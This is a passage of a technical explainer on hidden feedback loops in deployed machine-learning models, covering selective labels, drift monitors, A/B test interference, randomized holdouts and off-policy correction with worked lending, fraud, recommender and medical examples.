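Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for a loan every month, half of them salaried and half self-employed. If the bank lent to everyone, 5% of the salaried applicants and 8% of the self-employed would default. The bank's model correctly predicts 5% for the salaried, but it predicts 20% for the self-employed because its training data came from a recession that hit them hard. The bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, so it lends only to the salaried.

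| Reading | If the bank lent to everyone | With the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed share of applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Average predicted risk of applicants | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Average squared error on recorded outcomes | 0.068 | 0.048 |
| Borrowers' predicted risk minus their default rate | 6 points | 0 |
| Borrowers' default rate | 6.5% | 5% |

None of these readings would trigger an alarm, and the last three are better because of the refusals, yet the bank turns away 460 people a month who would have repaid.

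A monitor for input drift compares recent inputs with earlier ones, on the assumption that any important change will appear in the inputs. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, from concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. A triage model that alters when patients arrive causes covariate shift. The monitor can detect that shift, but not whether the model caused it. Follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital causes concept shift, which the monitor can't detect because patients' inputs at discharge are the same as before.

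A monitor for prediction drift compares recent scores with earlier ones, so it misses cases where the scores stay steady but are no longer correct. An unchanged model gives the same inputs the same scores even when the outcomes change. Retraining does change the scores, but the team expects that and usually starts a new baseline.

The error on recent labels compares predictions with the outcomes recorded since. It is reliable only if the labelled cases represent all cases, which they don't at the bank, and if the predictions didn't affect the outcomes. A self-fulfilling forecast can reach zero error because it breaks the second condition. For the 1,000 machines, the model's measured precision could be 0% or 100% depending only on how the team labelled repairs.

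A calibration check compares average predictions with average outcomes and relies on the same assumptions. The cancer centre's retrained model was well calibrated, but the centre still withheld radiotherapy from patients who needed it.

The event rate is how often the predicted outcome occurs. Teams compare it over time and assume that a change reflects the world rather than their own actions or records. At the bank, the event rate falls because the bank lends to fewer people. The rate can also stay the same while a loop is running. If an officer patrolling either of two districts finds a crime on 10% of days, the total number of discoveries stays the same however the department divides its patrols.

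In an A/B test, the bank would use a new model for a random share of applicants and compare its results with the old model's. A new model trained on the same records would probably refuse the self-employed too, so the test would show no difference. A better model that accepted them would have a default rate of 6.5% among its borrowers, compared with 5% for the old model, so a team that chose by default rate would keep the old one.

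### Fresh test data with the same gap

Testing a model on held-out data shows whether it has merely memorized its training examples, but doesn't help with the bank's problem. Even if the bank tested the model on all 6,000 loans it makes next year, every borrower would be salaried, so the test wouldn't show how well the model predicts repayment by other applicants.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example. Every applicant would repay a loan, and 90% of them have the feature x = −1 while 10% have x = +1. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and a maximum B, and the bank lends if θx is at least 0. With labels for all applicants, the best θ is 0, which gives everyone a predicted probability of 50%.

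If the bank starts with any θ above 0, however, it lends only to people with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. With B = 5, the model then predicts repayment with 99.3% probability for x = +1 and 0.7% for x = −1. New loans would keep confirming the 99.3%, and none would test the 0.7%. This θ is as far from the best one as the model allows, even though applicants don't react to the model. The example is contrived, since most models could learn that nearly everyone repays, but it proves that Perdomo and colleagues' convergence guarantee does not hold for retraining on accepted cases alone.

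The problem is older than machine learning. Medical researchers call it verification bias, and it arises when they estimate a test's accuracy only from patients whom doctors selected for a definitive diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on this bias from 1983 and studies a current case, predicting acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) from electrocardiograms. Whether a patient gets the confirming test depends on both the electrocardiogram and clinical information the model doesn't have.

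*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines how to evaluate a model when people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. One of its examples is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have failed to appear in court. Judges may also notice things that are not in the file, so the defendants they release may be safer than detained defendants whose files look identical.

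Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 70 of 100, and 12 of those 70 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 20 that the algorithm ranks as riskiest, as if it had detained them. If 8 of the remaining 70 failed to appear, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

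Contraction works even when judges act on information missing from the data, but the judges must have comparable cases, for example through random assignment. Contraction also can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. Once a single model makes all the decisions with one threshold, there are no lenient judges to learn from. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

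Another option is to ask experts what would have happened to patients whose outcomes are uncertain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded outcome. It uses the standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain and the experts' guesses for the rest. The guesses can be wrong, but they allow the evaluation to include the missing patients.

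A team can also report a range. Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of them default. If it knows nothing about the other 400, the default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3% to 43%. If it has good reason to believe that 10% to 40% of the rejected applicants would default, the range narrows to 7% to 19%. Valdrighi and colleagues use such ranges to train a model for the worst case among the rejected applicants. In their lending simulation, this performed almost as well as training with every label. The result depends on the range being right, and the lender has no recent loans to rejected applicants to check it against.

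### Replaying old decisions

Before releasing a new recommender, a team can replay old sessions and check what the new model would have chosen. Suppose the old system showed item A in 900 sessions and item B in 100, and users clicked in 10% of the A sessions and 12% of the B sessions. That makes 90 clicks on A and 12 on B.

The logs don't contain a user's reaction to an item she wasn't shown. If the team counts every such case as no click, a model that always chooses A gets 90 clicks in 1,000 sessions (9%), and one that always chooses B gets 12 (1.2%). B looks far worse, although users who saw B clicked on it more often than users who saw A clicked on A.

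The old system scores 10.2% on the same logs because it matches its own choices every time. No new model can beat that, since it gets credit only for clicks the old system obtained. The replay therefore mostly measures how closely a new model agrees with the old one. A team can make this mistake without noticing if it scores a ranking model by whether the items users clicked are at the top of the model's list.

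Dropping the unmatched sessions gives the right click rates, 10% for A and 12% for B, if the old system chose between them at random. But it might have shown B only to people it predicted would click on it. If those people make up 10% of users and click on B 12% of the time, and everyone else would click on it 5% of the time, showing B to everyone would produce a click rate of 5.7%. The team can correct for this selection if it logged the probability of each choice.

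### A/B tests with shared data or roads

An A/B test is reliable only if the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other, which isn't the case when both groups' models learn from the same data. Suppose the old recommender gets clicks in 10% of sessions. A new one also tries unfamiliar items, which lowers its click rate by 0.3 percentage points but provides data that would raise the rate by one point if all users had the new system. During a test on half the users, the new system collects half as much of this data, and both models gain 0.5 points from it. The new group reaches 10.2% and the old group 10.5%, so the new system appears worse, even though using it for everyone would raise the rate from 10% to 10.7%.

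An A/B test can give misleading results when the models it compares are trained on pooled data from all the test groups. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* calls this error symbiosis bias and uses a large A/B test on a global recommender system to confirm that it occurs in practice. A company can avoid it by training each model only on its own group's data, but each model then has less data. Pooled data can also hide an existing loop, as it could have in the Los Angeles police trial.

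The groups can also affect each other through a shared road. In the navigation example, with two roads and 2,000 drivers, the app's 1,000 followers all take road A and their trip lasts 25 minutes. To test a version that splits its users evenly between the roads, the company gives it to 500 of the followers. Road A then has 1,250 drivers and takes 22.5 minutes, while road B has 750 and takes 17.5. Users of the new version average 20 minutes and the other followers take 22.5, so the measured gain is 2.5 minutes. But the new version has also shortened the trip for the followers who don't have it. If all 1,000 had it, they would average 20 minutes instead of 25, which is twice the measured gain.

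In a shared market, a test can instead overstate the effect of a change. If better photos lead someone in the test group to book a holiday flat, the control group has one flat fewer to choose from. According to Columbia Business School, this kind of interference can bias a result by as much as 230%. A trial of smart car chargers would have a similar problem, because 1,000 cars can charge in the cheapest hour without affecting the price, but half a million would raise it.

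### Slow changes and moving baselines

Many alarms compare this week with recent weeks, so that seasonal changes don't set them off. Suppose the recorded failure rate falls by 1% every week, and the alarm sounds if the rate differs by more than 5% from the average of the previous four weeks. Each week's rate is only about 2.5% below that average, so after a year the rate has fallen by 41% without setting off the alarm. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would have sounded after six weeks, but seasonal changes would also set it off.

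If the team measures drift from the latest training data, retraining also moves the baseline. A loop that has settled is even harder to detect because nothing is changing any more.

### House prices that follow the estimate

Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a loop that improves a model's test results. The simulation uses a dataset of Boston house prices and an imaginary service that shows buyers and sellers the model's price estimate for each house. With probability p, called usage, they follow the estimate, and the simulation draws a sale price at random around it. Otherwise, the house sells at its price in the dataset. The parameter s, called adherence, sets how widely the drawn prices scatter around the estimate, as a multiple of the model's squared error. Despite its name, a lower s means that people follow the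 estimate more closely.

Each new sale replaced the oldest record. At regular intervals, Khritankov retrained the model on 75% of the current records and tested it on the other 25%. He measured R², the share of the variation in prices that the model explains, which is 1 for a perfect model. When people used the estimates often and followed them closely, R² climbed towards 1. A linear model started out worse than a more flexible model made of decision trees, but overtook it after several rounds. The test houses were not in the training data, but many had sold at prices based on the service's own estimates.

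A simplified calculation shows how misleading this can be. Let L₀ be the model's squared error on sales that ignore the estimate, and suppose it never changes. In the long run, the measured error L is

L = (1 − p) × L₀ + p × s × L, so L = L₀ × (1 − p)/(1 − ps).

With p = 0.7 and s = 0.3, the measured error is 38% of L₀, although the model is no better at predicting what independent buyers would pay. By this calculation, R² reaches 1 only if everyone uses the estimate, but Khritankov reports that it also tends to 1 at lower usage. In Malik and Manzoor's mathematical model of the housing market, an algorithm that learns from prices anchored to its estimates similarly comes to overestimate its accuracy.

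*Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems* (Khritankov, 2023) derives conditions for such loops. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov) then examines how the whole distribution of prediction errors changes over time. Its main theorem uses a scaling factor ψₜ, which is larger when the errors at step t are packed more tightly around zero. The errors shrink to zero if ψₜ grows without limit, and spread out without limit if ψₜ falls to zero.

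The experiments tested this on two synthetic datasets of 2,000 records, using three versions of linear regression. With p = 1 and s = 0, the errors shrank towards zero. With p = 1 and s = 3, they kept spreading, and with p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, they hardly changed. These results match the simplified formula, which gives zero in the first case, no finite limit in the second (where ps is above 1), and 99% of L₀ in the third.

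Veprikov and colleagues also propose a check for whether a system follows the same rule at every step. If it does, a team can extrapolate its long-term behaviour from a short period, and the logarithm of the density of errors at zero should follow a straight line over time. The simulations only partly confirmed the straight line, because one system that followed a constant rule mostly produced two straight segments. A more serious limitation is that errors also shrink when a model really improves, so the shape of the curve doesn't show whether a loop is responsible. The users in these simulations also never changed how closely they followed the predictions.

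### Tests that can reveal a loop

A team can begin by mapping who uses each prediction, what they do with it and which later records their actions could change. For house price estimates, the map would include sellers who set asking prices and buyers who decide what to offer. Khritankov's checklist starts with a similar question, whether the data come from people who rely on the predictions or from surroundings those people affect. It then treats p above 0.5 and s below 1 as a sign of a possible loop. But lower usage isn't necessarily safe, because the formula still gives a measured error 23% below L₀ when p = 0.3 and s = 0.3. The map also leaves out anyone the team doesn't know about, such as Sculley and colleagues' undeclared consumers, unless the team logs or restricts access to the predictions.

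A team can keep a frozen early version of the model running in the background as a baseline, without retraining it or acting on its predictions. In the retraining example with b = 0.5, the retrained model's error halves every round, but a frozen model that kept forecasting 100 would have errors of 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75. The widening gap shows that the outcomes have moved, but an outside cause could also produce it. At the bank, a frozen model wouldn't help detect the loop, because it would be scored on the same salaried borrowers.

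Khritankov also suggests the opposite warning sign. A simple baseline model should not keep getting more accurate, so if it does, people may be following the predictions. He bases this on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning algorithm is better than the others on average across all possible problems. The theorem doesn't rule out that house prices have become easier to predict for another reason, so an improving baseline justifies investigating but doesn't prove there is a loop.

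To separate the model's effect from outside causes, the team needs a comparable group that the model hasn't affected. If the bank lent to a random 25 of the 500 self-employed applicants each month, it would have 300 such loans after a year. About 24 would default, compared with the 60 that the model predicts. That difference is large enough to rule out a default rate of 20%, although the bank would have to make loans it expected to lose money on. A group that shares a road or a market with everyone else isn't suitable, because the model can still affect it indirectly.

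The team can also change the predictions slightly and measure the response, as Wager and colleagues proposed. A property website could raise the displayed estimate by 1% for a random half of the houses and lower it by 1% for the other half. If the houses with the higher estimates sold for 1% more than the others, prices would be moving half as much as the estimates, so b = 0.5. This works even if the loop has settled and the measured error is zero, but it takes a lot of data. If prices typically scatter by 10% around the estimates, the website needs about 3,200 sales in each group to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points.

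*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger version of this test, called CheckerBoard, which it describes as the first of its kind. The test divides the range of an input into bands and replaces the model's predictions with 1 in some bands and 0 in the others. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions. If a prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, their numbers should rise and fall with the swaps. An outside change would be unlikely to follow the same schedule.

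In simulations, CheckerBoard detected loops more often when they were stronger and when each prediction stayed in place for longer. When there was no loop, it still raised an alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the setup. Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the significance level at 1%, so 20% is far more than a user would expect, though they consider these rates promising. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 models have a loop, and the detector finds nine of them. At a false alarm rate of 20%, it also flags 18 of the other 90 models, so two thirds of its alarms are false.

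In tests of two standard drift detectors, DDM, which looks for rising error, missed every loop because these loops didn't raise the error and could even lower it. ADWIN, used to look for changes in the inputs, detected all but the weakest loops when paired with a model that caused one, and did better than CheckerBoard. But it can't distinguish such a loop from ordinary drift.

CheckerBoard works less well if the deployed model still handles many of the cases. In one simulation, its detection rate dropped noticeably when the model handled a quarter of them, because the model was already pushing the data towards a stable state and CheckerBoard has to find the loop before the data gets there. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real datasets with a known loop, so they added artificial loops to three existing datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan application datasets,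 except for the weakest loops. Detection failed on the credit card fraud dataset, where only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent.

CheckerBoard also requires deliberately wrong predictions for some cases. A shop might accept that for a few recommendations, but a hospital couldn't accept it for patients' risk scores.

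## Randomized holdouts, logged probabilities and off-policy correction

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and uses a model to score each payment for fraud risk. If a payment with a low score is fraudulent, the cardholder usually disputes it within a few weeks or months. Stripe blocks payments that score above a threshold, so nobody finds out whether they were fraudulent.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's system, Stripe manager Manapat gives the example of a model that starts blocking payments at the end of 2013. A year later, the team trains a new model in the same way on newer data, and it does much worse, both in validation and in use. Manapat blames the old model's blocking, which had changed the data. He says that fraudsters also change their methods, but that this didn't cause such a large decline. He gives no figures,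 so this is an insider's account of a production feedback loop, not a measurement of one. The abstract of another Manapat talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, explains that if a model blocks some kinds of fraud better than others, its successor learns mainly about the kinds that got through.

The simplest remedy he describes is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would block. These payments are a randomized holdout, a randomly chosen share of cases where the company doesn't apply the model's decision.

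Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 payments score above the threshold. The company lets 50 of them through, and 30 prove fraudulent. Each of the 50 represents 20 payments, so the estimate is 600 frauds among the 1,000, or a precision of 60%. With only 50 outcomes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. If the 99,000 lower-scoring payments include another 400 frauds, the model caught 600 of 1,000 frauds, a recall of 60%.

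Without the factor of 20, a team would put recall at 7%, because only 30 of the 430 recorded frauds had high scores. A new model trained on unweighted records would also learn mostly from the 400 frauds that the old model missed, so Manapat gives the payments in the holdout a weight of 20 in training as well.

The holdout lets 30 frauds through, but it also lets 20 honest customers complete their purchases. Legitimate payments may make up a large share of those blocked. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At these rounded rates, a million payments would include 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked payments, so about half of all blocked payments would be legitimate even if the model caught every fraud. It is unclear from the article whether Stripe still lets through some of the payments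 its model would block.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The same method works when the probability varies from case to case. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The deployed policy chooses at random, with known probabilities, and the log records four things for every case: the information available (x), the action taken (a), the result (r) and the action's propensity, or probability (p). A new policy would choose the action π(x). Its average result over N cases is then estimated by

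(1/N) × the sum of r/p over the cases where a = π(x).

Cases where the deployed policy took a different action count as zero. To see why the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, take a single case. Let r* be the result that the new policy's action would produce and p* the probability that the deployed policy takes that action. With probability p*, the case contributes r*/p*, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Its average contribution is

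p* × r*/p* + (1 − p*) × 0 = r*.

Every case therefore contributes, on average, what it would have under the new policy. If the new policy also chooses at random, the weight is the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old policy's. This is called off-policy correction because the data come from a different policy than the one being trained or evaluated.

In the example of replaying old recommendations, 10% of users click on item B 12% of the time and the rest click on it 5% of the time. Suppose there are 10,000 users, and the deployed recommender shows B to the first group with a probability of 90% and to the second with a probability of 10%. It shows B to 900 users in each group and gets 108 clicks from the first and 45 from the second, an overall click rate of 8.5%. Dividing each group's clicks by its probability of being shown B gives 108/0.9 + 45/0.1 = 570 clicks per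 10,000 users, or 5.7%, which is the correct rate for showing B to everyone. The urn correction for police patrols uses the same principle, but discards records instead of weighting them.

The proof fails if the propensity in the log is wrong. If the fraud team let through 5% of high-scoring payments but logged 10%, it would estimate 300 frauds instead of 600. The proof also fails if p* is zero, because then there are no outcomes to weight. At the bank that refuses every self-employed applicant, no formula can recover how many would have repaid.

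### When a few cases dominate

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single dataset. Suppose an action leads to a click 10% of the time, and the log contains 10,000 cases. If the deployed policy always took that action, the estimated click rate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The standard error rises to 0.44 points if the policy took the action half the time, and to 3.2 points if it took the action 1% of the time.

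Stripe's engineers had this problem when they tracked precision and recall over the preceding 90 days. If one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments goes through, that payment has a weight of 10,000. According to Manapat, such payments made the measured performance jump when they entered the 90-day window and again when they left it.

A standard remedy is clipping, which limits the influence of very large weights. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of advertising on Microsoft's search engine Bing, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) set the largest weights to zero and got consistent results with a cutoff at the fifth-largest weight. This biases the estimate, but they calculate a limit on the bias. With full coverage the weights average 1, so if they average 0.97 after clipping, about 3% of what the new policy would do is missing from the estimate. If every result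 lies between 0 and 1, the true average can be at most 0.03 higher than the estimate, apart from sampling error.

Bottou and colleagues report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to a small sample because the remedies differ. More data of the same kind will reduce the sampling error, but only more randomization will fill in the missing 3%.

Self-normalized estimators divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. If every user clicks and the weights happen to average 1.1, the ordinary estimate is an impossible click rate of 110%, while the self-normalized one is 100%. Self-normalizing usually reduces the variance but adds a small bias. Bottou and colleagues warn that it gives wrong results when the data cover some cases poorly. At the bank, 5% of the salaried borrowers default, and the self-employed half of the applicants get no loans. For a policy of lending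 to everyone, the ordinary estimate is a default rate of 2.5%, because it counts the missing half as zero. The self-normalized estimate is 5%, because it assumes that the missing half resembles the rest. The true rate is 6.5%. The bank could tell from the average weight of 0.5 that half the cases were missing, but not from the self-normalized estimate, because dividing by the weights removes that information.

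Doubly robust estimators add a model that predicts the result of each action. They average the model's predictions for the new policy and then use weighting only to correct the prediction errors:

(1/N) × the sum of [predicted result of π(x) + w × (r − predicted result of a)],

where w is 1/p if a = π(x) and 0 otherwise. If an order is worth $100 and has a weight of 20, it adds $2,000 to an ordinary weighted sum. If the model predicted $95, the weighting multiplies only the remaining $5. The estimate is correct on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right, which is where the name comes from. With correct propensities, even a poor model doesn't bias it, although it may do little to reduce the variance.

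*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the prediction model with a constant that is subtracted from every result before weighting and added back afterwards. The estimate stays unbiased because the weights average 1, and a formula gives the best constant. In simulated recommendation tasks, this method had lower errors than self-normalized and doubly robust estimators. That makes it attractive for teams without a good prediction model, but the simulations controlled the randomization, which guaranteed conditions that a real log may violate.

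### A check against live traffic at Bing

Manapat says a paper about advertising from Microsoft and Facebook inspired Stripe's method. That description fits the work of Bottou and colleagues, who wanted to know what would happen if Bing changed its reserves, the minimum scores an ad needs to appear above the search results instead of beside them. A/B testing such a change usually took a couple of months.

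Instead, for each search page in the experiment, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. Over five weeks, this produced data on 22 million pages. Bottou and colleagues reweighted the data to estimate prominent ads, clicks and revenue per page for a range of reserves. During the same weeks, Bing used reserves about 18% lower on a separate sample of pages. The results closely matched the estimates for an 18% reduction.

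The randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads compared with pages from the unmodified system, but did not significantly change clicks or revenue. The estimates were much less certain for reserves outside the range covered by the random multipliers.

Bottou and colleagues extended this range without collecting more data. Many multipliers lead to the same ads in the same positions, and users see only the ads. If any multiplier from 0.9 to 1.2 would have produced a given page, the weight can compare the two policies' probabilities of drawing a number in that range, rather than the exact number in the log. This makes extreme weights rarer. The method works for clicks, but the revenue calculation also has to include the prices of the clicked ads, which depend on the scores.

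This is strong evidence from production that the weights can predict the effect of a modest change. It doesn't cover the slower feedback loop in which advertisers change their bids or users learn to ignore irrelevant ads. The estimates assume that neither group reacts. The live comparison can't test this because Bing randomized by page, so the same users and advertisers could appear in both samples. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how relevant the ads are and how much advertisers benefit.

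### Microsoft's Decision Service

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) presents the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that explores, logs the results, trains a policy and deploys it in a continuous cycle. The news site MSN used it to order the stories on its home page. The system picked a story at random a third of the time, a much higher rate than the 5% or 10% that Narya's developers found best for Azure's servers, because a poor news story does less harm than a server crash.

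In A/B tests against the order chosen by MSN's editors, the Decision Service raised the click rate by more than 25% on one part of the page and by 5.3% on another with ten times the traffic. At Complex, a much smaller site, the gain over the editors was more than 30%. For TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for advertisements, revenue rose by 18% compared with a bandit algorithm that ignored the context. The paper's introduction gives a lower range for the three deployments, 14% to 25%. These gains show that the system works in production, but they don't measure how much damage a feedback loop had done, because the editors' order didn't come from a model trained on its own clicks and TrackRevenue's earlier system already explored.

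A team can reuse the logs to evaluate policies devised after the data were collected. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that testing a billion policies this way takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. But the policy with the highest estimate may rank first only because of a few large weights. Bottou and colleagues recommend choosing the policy with the highest lower bound instead, which favours policies that the data cover well.

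These methods depend on accurate logs, and Agarwal and colleagues describe several ways that logs become inaccurate. They introduced errors into real MSN data and compared a policy's estimated performance on the training data with its performance on later test data. With correct logs, the two differed by at most 5%.

| Error in the training data | Factor by which the two estimates differed |
|---|---|
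| Clicks on two popular articles arrive before the others | 1.3 |
| Editors override 10% of the choices, and the log keeps the old probabilities | 3.0 |
| The log includes the chosen action among the inputs | 8.7 |
| 20% of users' browsing histories have changed since the decision | 1.2 |
| Information about users is missing | 2.4 |

Editors' overrides can easily put the wrong probability in the log. Suppose the algorithm picks a sports story with a probability of 80%, and an editor replaces it with breaking news. If the log pairs the breaking news story with the 80%, its weight is calculated from the probability of the sports story, which nobody saw. The largest discrepancy arises when an input marks which story was displayed. Only the displayed story can get a click, so the policy can learn to rely on the mark, which doesn't exist yet when the policy has to choose a story for a new visitor.

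The Decision Service avoids these errors by logging the inputs, the action and its probability at the moment of the decision. It also waits the same amount of time for every result, ten minutes at MSN, so stories that attract quick clicks have no advantage. Agarwal and colleagues simulated the errors in the table, but say they had encountered the four data-collection errors in practice.

### Off-policy correction at YouTube

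Cursor avoids off-policy correction by collecting fresh reactions to each version of its model. A recommender with a large archive of clicks can reweight those clicks instead. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) did this at YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. REINFORCE, like Cursor's method, is a policy gradient method.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that shows why the correction matters. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new policy learns to show each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It therefore shows the middle items most often, and its average reward is 5.5, no better than choosing at random. With the correction, the new policy finds the best item.

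A page usually has room for several recommendations, so a policy that puts all its probability on one item is not ideal. The top-K version of the correction adjusts for this. In another simulation, the two best items had rewards of 10 and 9, and the rest had rewards of 1. The standard correction chose the best item almost every time, while the top-K version, set for two recommendations, split its choices between the top two about 60% to 40%.

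According to the survey, adding the standard correction led to a threefold change in a live A/B test. The survey discusses this as evidence that the correction altered the recommendations, which is relevant to the feedback loop but doesn't by itself show that users benefited. The developers later tested the top-K version against a system that already had the standard correction, so the two effects can't simply be added.

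*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends Chen and colleagues' method from single recommendations to series of them. The weight for a series is the product of the weights for its steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each recommendation, the weight is 32 after five steps and 1,024 after ten. Longer series can show whether a recommendation leads to a good session, but a few cases with large weights quickly come to dominate the result. The method also replaces the old policy's true probabilities with approximations, so the proof that it is unbiased holds only as far as the approximations are accurate.

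### How large a holdout should be

A larger holdout gives the next model better training data, but more people go without the current model's help. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, look for the size with the lowest total cost. If N is the number of people and n the number in the holdout,

total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. More training data lowers k₂, but each additional person lowers it by less than the one before.

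A simplified version shows how the best size depends on the population. Suppose each person in the holdout costs d more than a person with a perfect score, and errors in the score cost everyone else e/n on average. If the holdout is small compared with the population, the total extra cost is about dn + eN/n, which is lowest at

n = √(eN/d).

A population four times as large therefore needs a holdout only twice as large, and the share of people in it falls by half.

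Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin reduces the risk but has risks too, so doctors can use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it. Assuming 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update to the score every five years, the best holdout is 10,271 of the 400,000 pregnancies, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method with fewer assumptions gives 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise faster when the holdout is too small. They worked from published figures and synthetic patient data, and no hospital has tested these numbers.

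The holdout also has to be recent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues draw a new one shortly before each update so that the model learns patients' current risks. Frequent updates keep the score accurate but require more holdouts. They find that long-run cost in a growing population is lowest when each holdout grows with the cube root of the population and the time between updates shrinks by the same factor. With eight times as many people, each holdout would be twice as large and updates would come twice as often, so four times as many people would spend time in a holdout. The square-root rule applies when the time between updates is fixed.

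How long data stay useful varies widely. On MSN, a policy trained on one day's data achieved 73% of a freshly trained policy's click rate the next day and 46% the day after. A news site therefore has to explore continuously, while in the pre-eclampsia example, a score is assumed to be able to last five years.

### Who bears the cost

People in a holdout take a risk mainly for the benefit of others. In the pre-eclampsia example, they still get ordinary medical care, and doctors can still prescribe aspirin without the score. But Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' figures imply roughly 15 to 30 more cases among the 10,271 women in the holdout than if those women had also been given the score.

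They reply that the alternatives are worse. A score that a hospital never updates becomes inaccurate, and one refitted after doctors have acted on it underestimates the risk. Either way, every patient gets a worse score, whereas a holdout limits the harm to a few. Under their assumptions, the total harm from either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population, while the harm from using holdouts grows more slowly.

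This argument is convincing about the total number of cases, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital may impose the risk on particular patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and that hospitals must then use a less accurate score. They consider holdouts easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often adequate and a missed case isn't life-threatening.

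In payments, the harm from experimenting is mostly financial, so a company can set a budget for it. Manapat gives the example of a risk team that deliberately accepts $10,000 a month in fraud losses. The merchant normally has to repay a disputed charge, so the payment company should cover the loss if its experiment caused the fraud. A company cannot compensate in this way for a patient's death or an aircraft engine failure in flight.

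### Exploring only near the threshold

Manapat's preferred method lets through many payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. The model is least certain near the threshold, so each dollar of fraud losses buys more information there. The logged propensities also allow the team to evaluate other thresholds. In his small example, blocking above a score of 50 has an estimated precision of 56% and a recall of 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 increases precision to 100% without lowering recall. (The example has only four observed payments, so it illustrates the calculation, not Stripe's performance.)

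But a model can be certain and wrong. The bank's limit is a predicted risk of 10%, and its model wrongly predicts 20% for the self-employed. If the bank made exploratory loans only to applicants with predicted risks between 10% and 12%, it would never lend to a self-employed applicant and never discover the mistake.

Manapat avoids this by letting through perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 payments with the highest score. That is enough in principle, but it can be very slow. If 10,000 payments a month get the highest score and one in 10,000 goes through, the company needs more than four years to observe 50 such payments.

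A fraudster may also try the same card repeatedly. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of going through, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will. Manapat recommends letting a whole session through or blocking all of it. This also makes the cases closer to independent, which the calculation requires.

### Delaying an action instead of withholding it

A company could repair every flagged machine but randomize the date. In the maintenance example, 60 of 80 flagged machines would fail within a quarter if left unrepaired, or about 1.5% per day if the risk is constant. If the crew repairs eight machines a day in random order, the 80 machines wait an average of five days each, or 400 machine-days in total, and about six fail in that time. The estimated daily risk is therefore 6/400, or 1.5%, which correctly implies that about 75% would fail within a quarter without repairs.

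The random order prevents informative censoring because the repair date no longer depends on how close a machine is to failing. However, the delay causes about as many failures as leaving eight machines unrepaired for the whole quarter. Randomizing is mainly useful if the crew couldn't have repaired all 80 machines on the first day anyway, since it then sacrifices only the benefit of repairing the most urgent ones first. The estimate also assumes that the risk in the first ten days is typical of the quarter, which could be false if a crack grows slowly.

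Hospitals could similarly introduce a score clinic by clinic, in random order. The clinics still waiting would provide a comparison, but only until the last one had the score.

### Using variation that already exists

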